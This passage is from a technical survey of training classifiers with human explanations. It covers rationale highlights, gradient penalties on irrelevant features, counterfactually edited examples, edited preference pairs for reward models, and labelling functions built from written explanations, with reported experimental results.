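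Labelling more texts may improve a classifier's accuracy on familiar kinds of text more than marking the evidence for existing labels does. In *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text classification models?*, Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) used about 87,000 pathology reports to train a model to identify where a cancer started. Specialists had highlighted the evidence, usually a single short phrase per report, and the researchers added each of 96,679 highlights as an extra training example. Accuracy rose from 88.5% to 88.8%. Adding the same number of labelled reports instead raised it to 90.3%. The comparison doesn't account for specialists' time, and marking a phrase in a report they are already reading may be much quicker than labelling a new one. Even so, Metzner and colleagues recommend labelling more reports if accuracy is the priority.

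Larger language models can take highlights in the prompt without being trained on them. Kamp and colleagues cite two studies in which adding highlights improved models such as Mistral-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters, but programs, not people, produced those highlights.

Human highlights are also still used to show why a model reached its decision, particularly in hate-speech detection. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) trains a model's attention to match the words that at least half of the annotators marked, then presents the words with the most attention as the model's reason. This threshold discards words that only a few annotators marked, which may be worth keeping. In Kamp and colleagues' hate-speech experiments, models mostly gained more from words that at least one annotator had marked than from words that all had marked.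 *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) compares training on a single agreed set of highlights with training on graded highlights that preserve the disagreement.

An explanation of this kind still needs checking, since DeYoung and colleagues warn that attention does not reliably show which words a model used. A moderator could delete the displayed words and see whether the model's prediction changes.

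## Can people tell a model which features to ignore?

Besides highlighting the evidence for a label, a person can mark the parts of an example that should not affect the label, such as a watermark on a photograph. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) used such marks to penalise a neural network during training for depending on those parts.

The main test was Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a small grey patch in one corner. In the training images, each digit has its own shade of patch, from 255 for a 0 down to 30 for a 9, but in the test images the shade is random. An ordinary network classified 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 55% of the test images. The same network scored 96% on the original digits, which have no patches.

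### A penalty on the gradient

The penalty uses the input gradient, which measures how much the network's prediction would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. A large gradient inside the patch means that the prediction depends on the patch. Training minimises a loss with three terms:

$$L = -\sum_{n}\sum_{k} y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat{y}_{nk}\right)^2 +\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

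The first term is the ordinary penalty for wrong answers. For image n, y is 1 for the correct digit k and 0 for the others, and ŷ is the probability the network gives each digit.

The second term penalises wrong reasons. A is 1 if someone has marked pixel d of image n as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, so unmarked pixels add nothing. For each marked pixel, the term squares the gradient of the summed log probabilities. The number λ₁ sets the strength of the penalty. The third term is a standard penalty on large weights θ.

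Suppose a classifier tells two digits apart using two inputs that both equal 1, one from the pen strokes and one from the patch. If their weights add up to 2, the classifier gives the correct digit a probability of 0.88 and the first term is 0.13, however the weight is divided. The second term, before multiplying by λ₁, is 2.3 with all the weight on the patch, 0.6 with an even split and 0 with all the weight on the strokes. Training therefore moves the weight to the strokes.

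Lower confidence also reduces the penalty. If this classifier gives each digit a probability of 0.5, the second term is zero whatever the weights are. Ross and colleagues report that a network trained with too large a λ₁ does no better than guessing. Developers can't choose λ₁ by checking accuracy on held-out images, because those images contain the same misleading patches. Ross and colleagues instead recommend a value that makes the first two terms about equally large.

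With the patches marked as features to ignore, accuracy on the Decoy MNIST test images returned to its level on the original digits. The researchers had added the patches themselves, so nobody had to mark them by hand.

They also tested how many marked images the method needs, using tiny images of 5 × 5 coloured pixels. In one class, the four corners had the same colour and the three top-middle pixels all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. Either rule was enough to tell the classes apart, and a network trained only on the labels always learned the one about corners. Marking the corners as irrelevant in about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, made it learn the other rule. Fifty marked images were enough when every training batch included some of them.

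The method can work even without human marks. Ross and colleagues trained a network, had a program mark the pixels with the largest gradients as irrelevant, and trained another network with those marks. On Decoy MNIST, one round of this recovered the original accuracy. A person would still have to choose between the two networks, but that takes much less work than marking thousands of images.

### Features that share the same pixels

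A mark on an image only indicates a place, so it cannot separate two features in the same place, such as the size and colour of the toy box. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) tested a version of this problem in *Interpretations are Useful*, using digits whose colours matched their labels in training and were inverted in the test. An ordinary network got 0.2% of the test images right, and adding the gradient penalty made no difference.

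They instead penalised contextual decomposition scores. Contextual decomposition splits a network's output into the part that comes from a chosen group of pixels and the part that comes from the rest, by carrying the split through the network layer by layer. Training then penalises the gap between the group's contribution and a target, which is zero for an irrelevant patch. For the coloured digits, they penalised the contributions of single pixels, which carry colour but no shape. Accuracy rose to 31%, which is above the 10% expected from guessing but still poor.

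They also applied the method to photographs of skin lesions. About half of the harmless lesions had a colourful patch beside them and none of the cancers did, so a network could treat a patch as a sign that the lesion was harmless. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of cancers the network found with the share of its cancer verdicts that were correct:

| Training method | Test images without patches | All test images |
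|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary training without the patched images | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 0.61 | 0.60 |

The new penalty performed best, but leaving the patched images out of training achieved at least half of the improvement. The scores are averages of only three runs. The comparison may also be unfair to the gradient penalty, because it used so much memory that Rieger and colleagues had to use small batches and could try only a limited number of settings.

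Here too, a program found the patches, by looking for areas that differed in colour from typical white skin. People contributed only the judgment that the patches were irrelevant. The same approach worked on film reviews in which "he" or "she" indicated the label in the training data. A program found the pronouns, and penalising their use raised accuracy on test sentences containing them from 64% to 78%.

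### Correcting a model's explanation

People have to notice a misleading feature before they can mark it. In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, Teso and Kersting (2018) proposed showing people the model's explanations during training. Their program, CAIPI, chooses an unlabelled example, predicts its label and displays the words or pixels that most influenced the prediction. If the label is right but the explanation is wrong, the person marks the ones the model should have ignored.

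CAIPI turns each correction into new training examples. It copies the original, keeps the label and replaces the marked part with random values, so that the part no longer predicts the label. This works with any classifier, including those without gradients. On clothing images with decoy patches, one altered copy per image raised test accuracy from 48% to 82%, and three copies raised it to 85%, the same as the gradient penalty. The corrections came from a simulated annotator that never made a mistake or missed anything.

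Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues tried the approach on a real problem, recognising a fungal disease in sugar beet leaves (*Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, 2020). Their network was 99% accurate on hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths of light. Explanations of its predictions showed that it often identified infected samples from the agar, the nutrient gel under each piece of leaf. The agar under healthy and infected leaves reflected light differently.

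A plant biologist decided that the background was never a valid reason for a prediction and supplied masks separating leaf from background. Training with a gradient penalty reduced accuracy on images from the same source to 95%. The researchers then created a shifted test by replacing the background of the test images with average values. On this test, the uncorrected network scored 50%, no better than guessing, and the corrected one scored 82%. With a different average, the scores were 81% and 87%, so the size of the benefit depends a lot on how the background is replaced. A second network, trained on ordinary colour images, kept using the background under every setting they tried.

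### Random regions work just as well

None of these results shows that the location of the marks helped, because any penalty can change what a network learns. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) tested whether human marks have any effect beyond that in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about pictures.

Models can often answer such questions without using the picture, because some answers are more common than others. The benchmark VQA-CPv2 exposes this by changing how often each answer occurs between the training and test data. For example, "no" is more common than "yes" in the training data but less common in the test data.

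Two methods from 2019, HINT and SCR, use human annotations to make models depend more on the relevant parts of the picture. HINT ranks regions by how strongly they affect the correct answer and by how much attention people paid to them, and penalises differences between the two rankings. SCR identifies the important regions from people's written explanations and penalises the model if an unimportant region affects the correct answer more than an important one does. Both improved accuracy on the benchmark by 8 to 10 points.

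Shrestha and colleagues retrained both methods with the wrong regions. In one version they reversed the human scores, so that the least relevant regions counted as the most important. In another they gave each region a random score, and in a third they drew new random scores on every pass through the data. They ran each version five times:

| Regions treated as important | Test accuracy, HINT | Test accuracy, SCR |
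|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Regions relevant to people | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Regions irrelevant to people | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random regions | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random regions, redrawn on every pass | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The differences between the versions were not statistically significant, and about 90% of test questions had the same outcome, right or wrong, whether or not the regions came from people. The improvement came almost entirely from yes/no questions. With regions from people, HINT raised accuracy on yes/no questions from 41% to 65%, but only from 12% to 14% on counting questions, which depend heavily on finding the right objects.

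Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the extra penalty acted as regularisation, which stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. It weakened the model's tendency to answer "no", which helps when "yes" becomes the more common answer. To check this, they removed the regions and added a penalty that pushed the scores of all answers towards zero, including the correct one. With this penalty applied to 1% of the training data, the model reached 48.9% accuracy. On the companion benchmark VQAv2, where the common answers stay common, HINT and SCR with human regions lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

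On questions whose answer wasn't yes, no or a number, SCR scored slightly higher with human regions (48.0%) than with irrelevant ones (46.4%) or random ones (45.1%). It did worse with human regions on yes/no questions, so the gain didn't show in its overall accuracy. The significance tests covered only overall accuracy, so these differences may be due to chance.

### Better saliency maps, no better diagnosis

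Even when human marks change what a model depends on, its accuracy may not improve. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) compared accuracy with how much each saliency map overlapped with the region an expert considered relevant. A saliency map shows the pixels that most affected a prediction.

In one task, networks had to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, each taken from one of two directions. In training, 90% of the pneumonia cases came from one direction, and in the test 90% came from the other. Viviano and colleagues measured accuracy as the probability that a network rates a random X-ray with pneumonia as more suspicious than a random one without, so guessing gives 0.5. Networks trained in the ordinary way scored 0.20, because they had learned to recognise the direction. Networks trained with the gradient penalty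 of Ross and colleagues scored 0.21.

A related penalty, GradMask, increased the overlap with the expert's region from 0.10 to 0.17 but scored 0.49, no better than guessing. The best method, ActDiff, scored 0.68 although its overlap fell to 0.08. ActDiff gives the network each X-ray and a copy with the pixels outside the expert's region scrambled, and penalises differences between the network's internal representations of the two. When direction and disease were unrelated, ActDiff lowered the score from 0.76 to 0.60.

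Overlap and accuracy did rise together in an artificial task, where networks counted crosses and the misleading cue was a box in a corner. X-rays are harder because changing the direction they are taken from alters the whole picture, including the expert's region. A network can also learn a pattern inside that region and then respond to it outside. Viviano and colleagues caution that they used small datasets and large shifts. If their result holds more widely, it is a problem for methods like CAIPI, because a person who sees a sensible explanation may approve a network that still fails on new data.

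### Which results survive a fair control?

A fair control keeps the method, the penalty strength and the size of the marked area the same, and moves only the marks. Shrestha and colleagues also recommend reporting accuracy on the training data, since a model that really uses the picture should not do drastically worse there. That test needs some care, because accuracy can fall when a network stops using a cue that works in the laboratory. The beet network's fall from 99% to 95% is roughly what one would expect in that case.

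Another check tests directly what a model depends on. *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA* (2023) runs each question three times: with all the objects in the picture, with only the relevant ones, and with only the irrelevant ones. A model passes if its answer stays the same with the relevant objects alone and changes with the irrelevant ones alone. This can reveal whether human marks changed the model, but showing that they caused any gain in accuracy still requires a random-region control.

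The experiments on tiny coloured images come close to passing the control. Ross and colleagues found that marking the three top-middle pixels as irrelevant let the network learn from fewer images, while marking the four corners reduced its accuracy unless it had enough training data. Both tests used the same penalty and marked areas of almost equal size, so regularisation alone cannot explain the opposite effects. Teso and Kersting used the same images and simulated corrections supporting each rule in turn. A classifier designed to use few features moved towards whichever rule the corrections supported, but one that spreads its weight over many features barely changed.

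The evidence for the beet leaves is weaker. Replacing the background does test whether the network relies on it, but the corrected network was compared with an uncorrected one, so random masks might have produced part of the gain. For the skin lesions, the relevant comparison is with leaving out the patched images, which did only 0.02 worse.

Visual question answering was also an unusually hard case for human marks. The misleading cue was how often each answer occurred, but people marked regions of the picture, so their marks didn't identify what the model should ignore. In the more successful experiments, on Decoy MNIST and the beet images, the marks covered the cue itself. Those experiments also applied one rule to every image, such as "ignore the background". There is much less evidence that marking images one by one is worth the effort.

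Results for text are mixed too. A comparison cited by Hartmann and Sonntag found that penalising incorrect feature importance worked slightly better than teaching a model to predict the highlights, and needed fewer training examples. But Kamp and colleagues tested an attention penalty and found that it helped each model on only about half of the tasks. Contextual decomposition may be difficult to use on language models. It needs special rules for each type of layer, and according to *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019), this could rule out networks based on attention.

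Marks also describe only one example at a time. *Talking Back* (2025) suggests letting people explain how two examples differ. It starts from Frank, a system that asks for confirmation when a person gives similar examples different labels. The person could reply that some property is much larger in one example than in the other. Splitting that reply into one explanation per example would lose the information about what the examples have in common. Reasons for preferring one option to another are often comparisons of this kind.

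## Do minimally edited examples do the work of an explanation?

*Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) presents film reviews that workers edited just enough to change their correct label. One review described a scene as one of the worst ever in a sports movie and gave 3 stars out of 10. A worker made it positive by changing "worst" to "wildest" and 3 to 8.

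The edit works as an explanation because the two versions differ only in those words. The words must matter, since changing them was enough to reverse the label. Unchanged words, such as "sports movie", don't decide the label, because they appear in both a negative review and a positive one.

### Revised reviews and sentence pairs

Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk revised 2,500 reviews. They had to make the opposite label correct, keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. After checking the results by hand, Kaushik and colleagues kept one revision for each of 2,440 reviews, of which 1,707 were for training and 488 for testing. Each revision took about five minutes. Two workers revised each review, and of the positions that either worker edited, on average only about a quarter were edited by both, so a single revision shows just one of many ways to reverse a review's label.

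The second task used the same kind of sentence pairs as e-SNLI, with the same three labels. In one pair, the first sentence described some students inside a lecture hall and the second said they were indoors. A worker made this a contradiction by changing the second sentence to say the students were on a soccer field. Workers edited each sentence to fit each of the other two labels, which gave four revisions per pair. The final dataset had 2,266 original pairs and 9,064 revisions.

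The table shows the accuracy of two film-review classifiers, a linear support vector machine and BERT:

| Training reviews | Linear, on originals | Linear, on revisions | BERT, on originals | BERT, on revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 originals | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,707 revisions | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| Both together | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| About 3,400 originals | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

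The linear classifier trained on originals did no better than guessing on revisions, and the one trained on revisions did little better than guessing on originals. Words like "horror" are part of the reason. Horror films tended to get negative reviews, but workers had no reason to remove the word, so in the revisions it tended to appear in positive reviews. Suppose 70 of 100 reviews containing "horror" are negative. Their revisions are 70 positive and 30 negative reviews, so the combined set has 100 of each and the word no longer predicts the label.

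These results may overstate the method's benefit, because the same pool of workers produced the revisions for training and testing. BERT could tell revised reviews from originals 77% of the time, so the revisions had recognisable patterns. Reviews from other sources are a better test. On Yelp reviews, BERT scored 89.4% after training on the combined set and 85.3% after training on the same number of originals. The combined set did better in 14 of 15 such comparisons, which covered five types of model and three sources of text.

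For sentence pairs, many of the original labels could be guessed without reading the first sentence. A network that saw only the second sentence got 69% right. BERT trained on a mix of 8,300 original and revised pairs scored 64.6% on pairs with a revised first sentence, while BERT trained on 8,300 original pairs scored 44.6%. On original pairs, however, the model trained on the mix scored 4.3 points lower than the model trained only on originals.

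### Scrambling the edited words

In *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020), Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues tested whether the words that workers edited are the ones that convey sentiment. In the original training reviews, they replaced either those words or the unedited words with random words. If the edited words convey the sentiment, replacing them should hurt performance most on Yelp, where cues such as film genre are less useful.

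| Words replaced in training | Linear, film reviews | Linear, Yelp | BERT, film reviews | BERT, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8% | 79.9% | 87.4% | 83.7% |
| All edited words | 76.7% | 51.5% | 69.0% | 52.3% |
| All unedited words | 78.0% | 81.4% | 71.3% | 70.1% |

The linear classifier behaved as predicted, and its accuracy on Yelp improved slightly when its training reviews were nonsense apart from the edited words. BERT lost accuracy on Yelp whether the edited or the unedited words were scrambled, but it lost much less when they were the unedited ones. Replacing only 10% to 30% of the unedited words raised its Yelp accuracy to about 85%.

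Words chosen by a network's attention did not show the same pattern. The linear classifier's accuracy on Yelp was 75.9% with those words scrambled and 74.4% with all the others scrambled. The human highlights that Zaidan and colleagues collected in 2007 also gave a less clear result with this classifier (59% and 62%), although the highlights came from a different set of reviews.

Kaushik and colleagues also tested whether four programs that reverse a review's sentiment could replace human editors. BERT scored 86.6% on Yelp with human revisions, 84.7% with revisions from the best program and 84.3% with original reviews alone. The programs date from 2017 to 2020, so these results are weak evidence about the language models that write such edits now.

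### Edits compared with new examples

The benefits for sentence pairs did not carry over to new kinds of text. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, on the same 8,300 original and revised pairs. They compared it with versions trained on 8,300 unedited pairs or on only the 1,700 originals that had been revised. They tested the models on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs from ten sources of text.

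Adding the revisions to the 1,700 originals helped, but no more than adding the same number of unedited pairs. One likely reason is that minimal edits repeat most of the original wording. The revised set had 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the unedited set. Since writing a new example takes workers about as long as editing an old one, Huang and colleagues saw no obvious value in paying for edits as training data.

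Minimally edited examples can also be used to test models. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) defines a contrast set as a sample of examples close to a given one, each with its correct label. A model passes only if it gets every example in the set right, which is a stricter test than average accuracy. The linear classifier trained on original film reviews got 80% of originals right but only 51% of revisions, so it got both versions right for at most 51% of reviews.

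### Valid features that nobody edits

An edit can also teach a model to ignore something that matters. In an example from Joshi and He (2021), *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, the first sentence describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The second says that the two children near her are eating something, which follows from the first. A worker makes it a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". Changing "two" to "three" would also have made it a contradiction, but a model trained on the worker's edit can learn to ignore the number.

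Suppose a training set has 100 pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first and 100 in which it contradicts the first. In ordinary data, perhaps 50 of the contradictions have the wrong verb and 50 have the wrong number, so a model can learn to check both. If workers instead create all 100 contradictions by changing the verb, the number is correct in all 200 pairs and doesn't help predict the label. A model that checks only the verb gets every training pair right, but it accepts "the three children are eating something" as true even when the first sentence says two children are eating.

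According to the perturbation-diversity objection, edits teach a model only about the kinds of feature that people happen to change. If nobody edits a valid feature, training treats it the same way as "horror" in the film reviews. Joshi and He show this mathematically for a simple linear model in which the valid features and the spurious cues are equally strong. In that model, if the edited features account for less than about 77% of the valid features' combined strength, training with edits produces more error than training without them.

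They then sorted real edits by type and trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs plus 700 revisions of a single type. When those revisions only inserted words, the model scored 79.3% on other insertions but 67.8% on revisions that replaced words, below the 75.2% that RoBERTa scored on those replacements after training on 1,400 unedited pairs. Edits that replaced whole phrases transferred better, probably because this broad category includes many smaller changes. Using more types of edit improved accuracy on MNLI with the same number of training examples.

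Edits can strengthen a spurious cue. Words like "not" already tended to signal a contradiction in the unedited pairs, and did so more strongly after the revisions. On a test where negation words appear in sentences that are not contradictions, accuracy was 57.5% after training on the unedited pairs and 49.6% after training on the revised set. Huang and colleagues found the same weakness, and in their results the revised set did worse than even the 1,700 originals alone.

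Edits may have worked better for film reviews because a worker usually has to change most of a review's opinions to reverse it, whereas changing one word is often enough to make one sentence contradict another. The strength of the model matters too. On MNLI, the revised set made almost no difference to BERT (60.2% against 59.7%) but lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from 73.8% to 70.0%. RoBERTa had been pretrained on more text and may already have been able to learn from the varied features in ordinary examples.

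Later work used language models to produce more varied edits. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) dropped the requirement that edits be minimal and let a model rewrite reviews more freely. In some settings, classifiers trained on its rewrites did better than those trained on human edits. *CORE* (2022), which retrieves relevant text before editing, also reports gains over human-edited reviews and attributes them to diversity. However, the more a rewrite changes, the harder it is to tell which change mattered.

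### Edited answers for reward models

The two answers in a preference comparison usually differ in many ways at once, but editing one answer can produce a pair that differs mainly in one way. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called Crome that is built on this idea. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, writes all the edits. It lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and then rewrites the answers.

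Crome adds two kinds of pair to the original comparisons. For the first kind, Gemini worsens one quality of a good answer or improves one quality of a poor answer, and the better version is labelled as preferred. For the second kind, Crome places two answers under an unrelated question, where neither is useful, and labels them a tie. The ties are meant to counter side effects of the edits. If making an answer clearer also made it longer, the first kind of pair could teach the reward model to favour length. Under an unrelated question, the clearer, longer answer should score no higher than the other.

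If Δ is the difference between the two rewards, a tie adds this penalty:

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\ln \sigma(\Delta) + \ln \sigma(-\Delta)\right]$$

The penalty is smallest, at 0.69, when the rewards are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. Crome doesn't need a list of spurious cues and doesn't use a person's stated reason to decide which features to swap.

Srivastava and colleagues tested Crome on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model prefers the better of two answers. They compared it with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons. These are the results for the set-up with the highest overall score, which used Gemma-2-9B:

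| RewardBench category | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.9% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| Difficult chat | 63.6% | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| Safety | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| Reasoning | 85.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
| Average | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |

Crome had a higher average than RRM in all six set-ups, by 1.1 to 5.5 points, with the largest gains in safety and reasoning. It did worse on ordinary chat in five of the six set-ups and on difficult chat in three. In the set-up shown, it did better than RRM on 21 of 23 types of change that should not affect an answer's quality, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. But its accuracy still fell by about 20% under such changes, compared with 22% for RRM.

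The edits explain only part of the improvement, because every version of Crome that included ties did better than a version with edits alone. A weaker editor, Gemma-3-27B, still raised the average to 85.2%, which Srivastava and colleagues take as a sign that the method does more than pass on the editor's knowledge. These comparisons don't show whether the editor could have helped as much by labelling new, unedited answers. Edited sentence pairs failed that kind of control.

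Edits by language models also need checking, because a model told to change one quality may change others. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), which uses edits to explain what a reward model responds to, GPT-5-mini rated simple rewrites 9.4 out of 10 when they added a quality and 8.0 when they removed one. A more careful procedure raised the score for removals to 9.3. *DynaCF* (2026) uses fixed rules instead. For example, it shortens a preferred answer only when that answer is much longer than the rejected one. By default, it discards any edit that shares less than 55% of its words or word fragments with the original.

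People wrote the edits in *HelpSteer3* (2025), which trains one model to revise answers in response to feedback and another to tell good revisions from bad ones. The edits were meant to improve the answer as a whole, so they don't isolate a single reason for preferring it. Crome's edits do isolate a quality, but it comes from a list generated by Gemini. If someone preferred an answer because it was short and brevity wasn't on the list, the edits would not reveal that reason, and the ties could train the reward model to ignore brevity.

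## Can written explanations be turned into rules that label new data?

A written explanation often describes a test that a program could run on other examples. Someone might label an email as phishing because it asks for a bank account number, and a program could check thousands of other emails for the same request. Weak supervision means training a classifier on labels from imperfect sources, such as rules drawn from explanations, instead of labels that people assign one by one.

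The first step is to translate each explanation into a formal language that a computer can execute. Srivastava, Labutov and Mitchell (2017) did this with a semantic parser in *Joint Concept Learning and Semantic Parsing from Natural Language Explanations*. Crowd workers wrote 235 statements describing seven kinds of email, such as meeting requests, and the parser turned each statement into a yes/no test. The parser learned without examples of correct translations, by preferring translations that helped to separate one kind of email from the others.

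The test results then became inputs to a classifier. With only ten labelled emails, it reached an average F1 score of 0.60, compared with 0.49 for the best classifier that used only the words of the emails. Translating the statements by hand raised the score to 0.64.

### From one sentence to thousands of labels

*Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations* (Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues, 2018) presents a system, BabbleLabble, that instead turns each translated sentence into a labelling function, which labels some examples and abstains on the rest. In one task, the system had to decide whether a sentence from a news article suggested that two people were married.

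One sentence mentions Joan Ridsdale, who received a large tax bill when "her husband Gordon died". The annotator labels Joan and Gordon as married because "her husband" is within three words of person 2 (Gordon).

The parser produces every reading of this explanation that its grammar allows, skipping words it doesn't recognise. The correct reading is a function that labels a pair as married if "her husband" appears within three words of the second name, and otherwise abstains. Suppose the parser also produces two misreadings, one that measures the distance from the first name and another that drops the condition and labels every pair as married.

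Two kinds of filter then remove bad readings. The semantic filter runs each function on the sentence the annotator was explaining and discards it if it doesn't reproduce the annotator's label. The first misreading fails this test because "her husband" is a long way from "Joan Ridsdale", so the function abstains on a pair the annotator labelled as married. The pragmatic filters discard functions that give every example the same label, such as the second misreading, and functions that largely duplicate others. If several readings of one explanation survive, BabbleLabble keeps the one that labels the fewest examples.

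The surviving function then runs on about 22,000 unlabelled examples. It would correctly label Maria and David as married in "Maria thanked her husband David", but it would also wrongly label Anna and Peter as married in "Anna introduced her husband to Peter". Functions from other explanations may give conflicting labels, so a statistical model combines the labels into a probability for each example.

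Finally, an ordinary classifier trains on these probabilities. It can learn useful phrases that no annotator mentioned. In a task about chemicals that cause diseases, one of its strongest features was the phrase "could produce a" between the names of the chemical and the disease. On average, the classifier's F1 score was 4.3 points higher (on a scale of 0 to 100) than the combined votes alone scored.

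### Weighting the votes

The voting model comes from *Data Programming* (2016) and gives more weight to functions that it estimates to be more accurate. A function with accuracy a gets a weight of ln(a/(1 − a)), which is 2.20 when a is 0.9 and 0.41 when a is 0.6.

Suppose function A has an accuracy of 0.9, and B and C each have an accuracy of 0.6. A votes that a couple is married, and B and C vote that they are not. A majority vote would side with B and C, but their combined weight is only 0.81. If both labels were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the couple is married is:

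$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.4}{0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times 0.6 \times 0.6} = 0.80$$

The numerator is the chance that A is right while B and C are both wrong. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that A is wrong while B and C are both right.

The model has no correct labels to check the functions against, so it estimates their accuracy from how often they agree. A and B agree when both are right (0.9 × 0.6) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.4), which adds up to 58% of the time. A and C also agree 58% of the time, and B and C agree 52%. If all three functions are better than guessing, only accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 produce these rates. In practice, BabbleLabble searches for the weights that make all the observed votes most probable.

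This reasoning assumes that the functions are conditionally independent, meaning that for examples with the same true label, a mistake by one function doesn't make a mistake by another more likely. People's reasons often overlap, which violates this assumption. For example, if C is B in different words, the two agree 100% of the time, so the same calculation gives an estimated accuracy of 100% for B and C but only 58% for A. BabbleLabble's filters reduce this problem by removing duplicates, and *Data Programming* lets users declare that two functions are related.

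### Labels saved and parser errors

Hancock and colleagues collected 30 explanations for each of three tasks. The third task was to decide whether a kinase, a type of enzyme, affects a particular protein. Writing 30 explanations took about as long as assigning 60 labels. The table gives F1 scores:

| Task | 30 explanations | 60 labels | Labels needed to match 30 explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married couples | 50.1 | 15.9 | 3,000 to 10,000 |
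| Chemicals and diseases | 42.3 | 32.6 | 1,000 to 3,000 |
| Kinases and proteins | 47.3 | 42.1 | 150 to 300 |

They describe this as 5 to 100 times faster, but those figures compare the number of explanations with the number of labels. An explanation took twice as long as a label, so the actual speedup is about half that. Ordinary labels also outperform explanations once there are enough of them. With 1,000 labels, the protein classifier scored 57.6.

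The conditions were favourable in some ways. Annotators saw a list of the kinds of statement the parser could handle, and for the disease task, someone translated existing Python rules into English. Both methods also chose their settings using between 773 and 2,796 labelled examples that the table doesn't count.

Parser errors mattered very little after filtering. Only 10% to 23% of the functions the parser produced were correct translations, but 84% to 89% of those that passed the filters were. The filters raised the average F1 score from 31.2 to 46.6, and a perfect parser, which the researchers simulated by hand, scored only 46.8. When they instead used the translations as inputs to a classifier, as in the email study, a perfect parser raised the score from 37.1 to 42.3.

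A correctly translated explanation can still produce an inaccurate rule. Hancock and colleagues took correctly translated rules, changed one element at a time, and found a more accurate rule 57% of the time. One annotator wrote that a couple was married because "husband" came right before person 1. That rule was right 13.6% of the time, while the same rule for person 2 was right 66.2% of the time. The researchers used the test data to find these improvements, so this wasn't a practical way to correct the rules. But it suggests that people are better at pointing to useful evidence than at stating the exact rule.

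### Replacing exact rules with language models

Rules made from explanations are often too narrow. In *Learning from Explanations with Neural Execution Tree*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2019) give the example of an explanation that a restaurant review is positive about the price because "fair" comes directly before "price". A rule that follows this wording exactly misses "reasonable price" and even "a fair enough price". The researchers found that such rules were usually right when they applied but rarely applied, because people include many details to make sure an explanation fits the example in front of them.

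The NExT system keeps the parser but scores how closely a sentence matches each condition. A neural network estimates how similar words are, such as "reasonable" and "fair". A word slightly farther away than the rule allows gets a lower score instead of zero. If two conditions joined by "and" score 0.9 and 0.8, the whole rule scores 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. Each unlabelled sentence gets the label of the rule it matches best, and sentences with higher scores count for more in training.

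The table compares F1 scores for NExT, for exact rules combined by voting, and for an ordinary classifier trained on as many labels as people could assign in the same time. The first two datasets are about relations between people, places or things, and the others are about opinions in reviews:

| Dataset | Exact rules | Labels only, same annotation time | NExT |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACRED | 30.8 | 30.4 | 45.6 |
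| SemEval | 43.9 | 54.1 | 63.5 |
| Restaurant reviews | 71.2 | 71.4 | 75.8 |
| Laptop reviews | 61.5 | 52.0 | 62.8 |

Most of the benefit of softer matching came from recognising similar words. When Wang and colleagues required exact word matches again, NExT's score fell by 3.8 to 8.9 points.

A language model can also write the rules, as in *Teach me how to Label* (2021), or replace the parser. In *ExpBERT* (2020), Murty, Koh and Liang first trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They then gave it pairs consisting of a sentence from the data and an explanation, such as that the two people went on a honeymoon. BERT's internal representation of each pair, a list of 768 numbers, became an input to a classifier. The same 40 or so explanations apply to every sentence, so nobody has to explain new cases, but the classifier still needs labelled examples to learn from.

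| Method | Married couples (F1) | Chemicals and diseases (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 52.9 | 49.7 |
| Parser, explanations written to suit it | 58.3 | 49.7 |
| Parser, freely worded explanations | 53.6 | 49.1 |
| ExpBERT, freely worded explanations | 63.5 | 52.4 |
| ExpBERT, explanations with random words | 56.4 | 49.6 |

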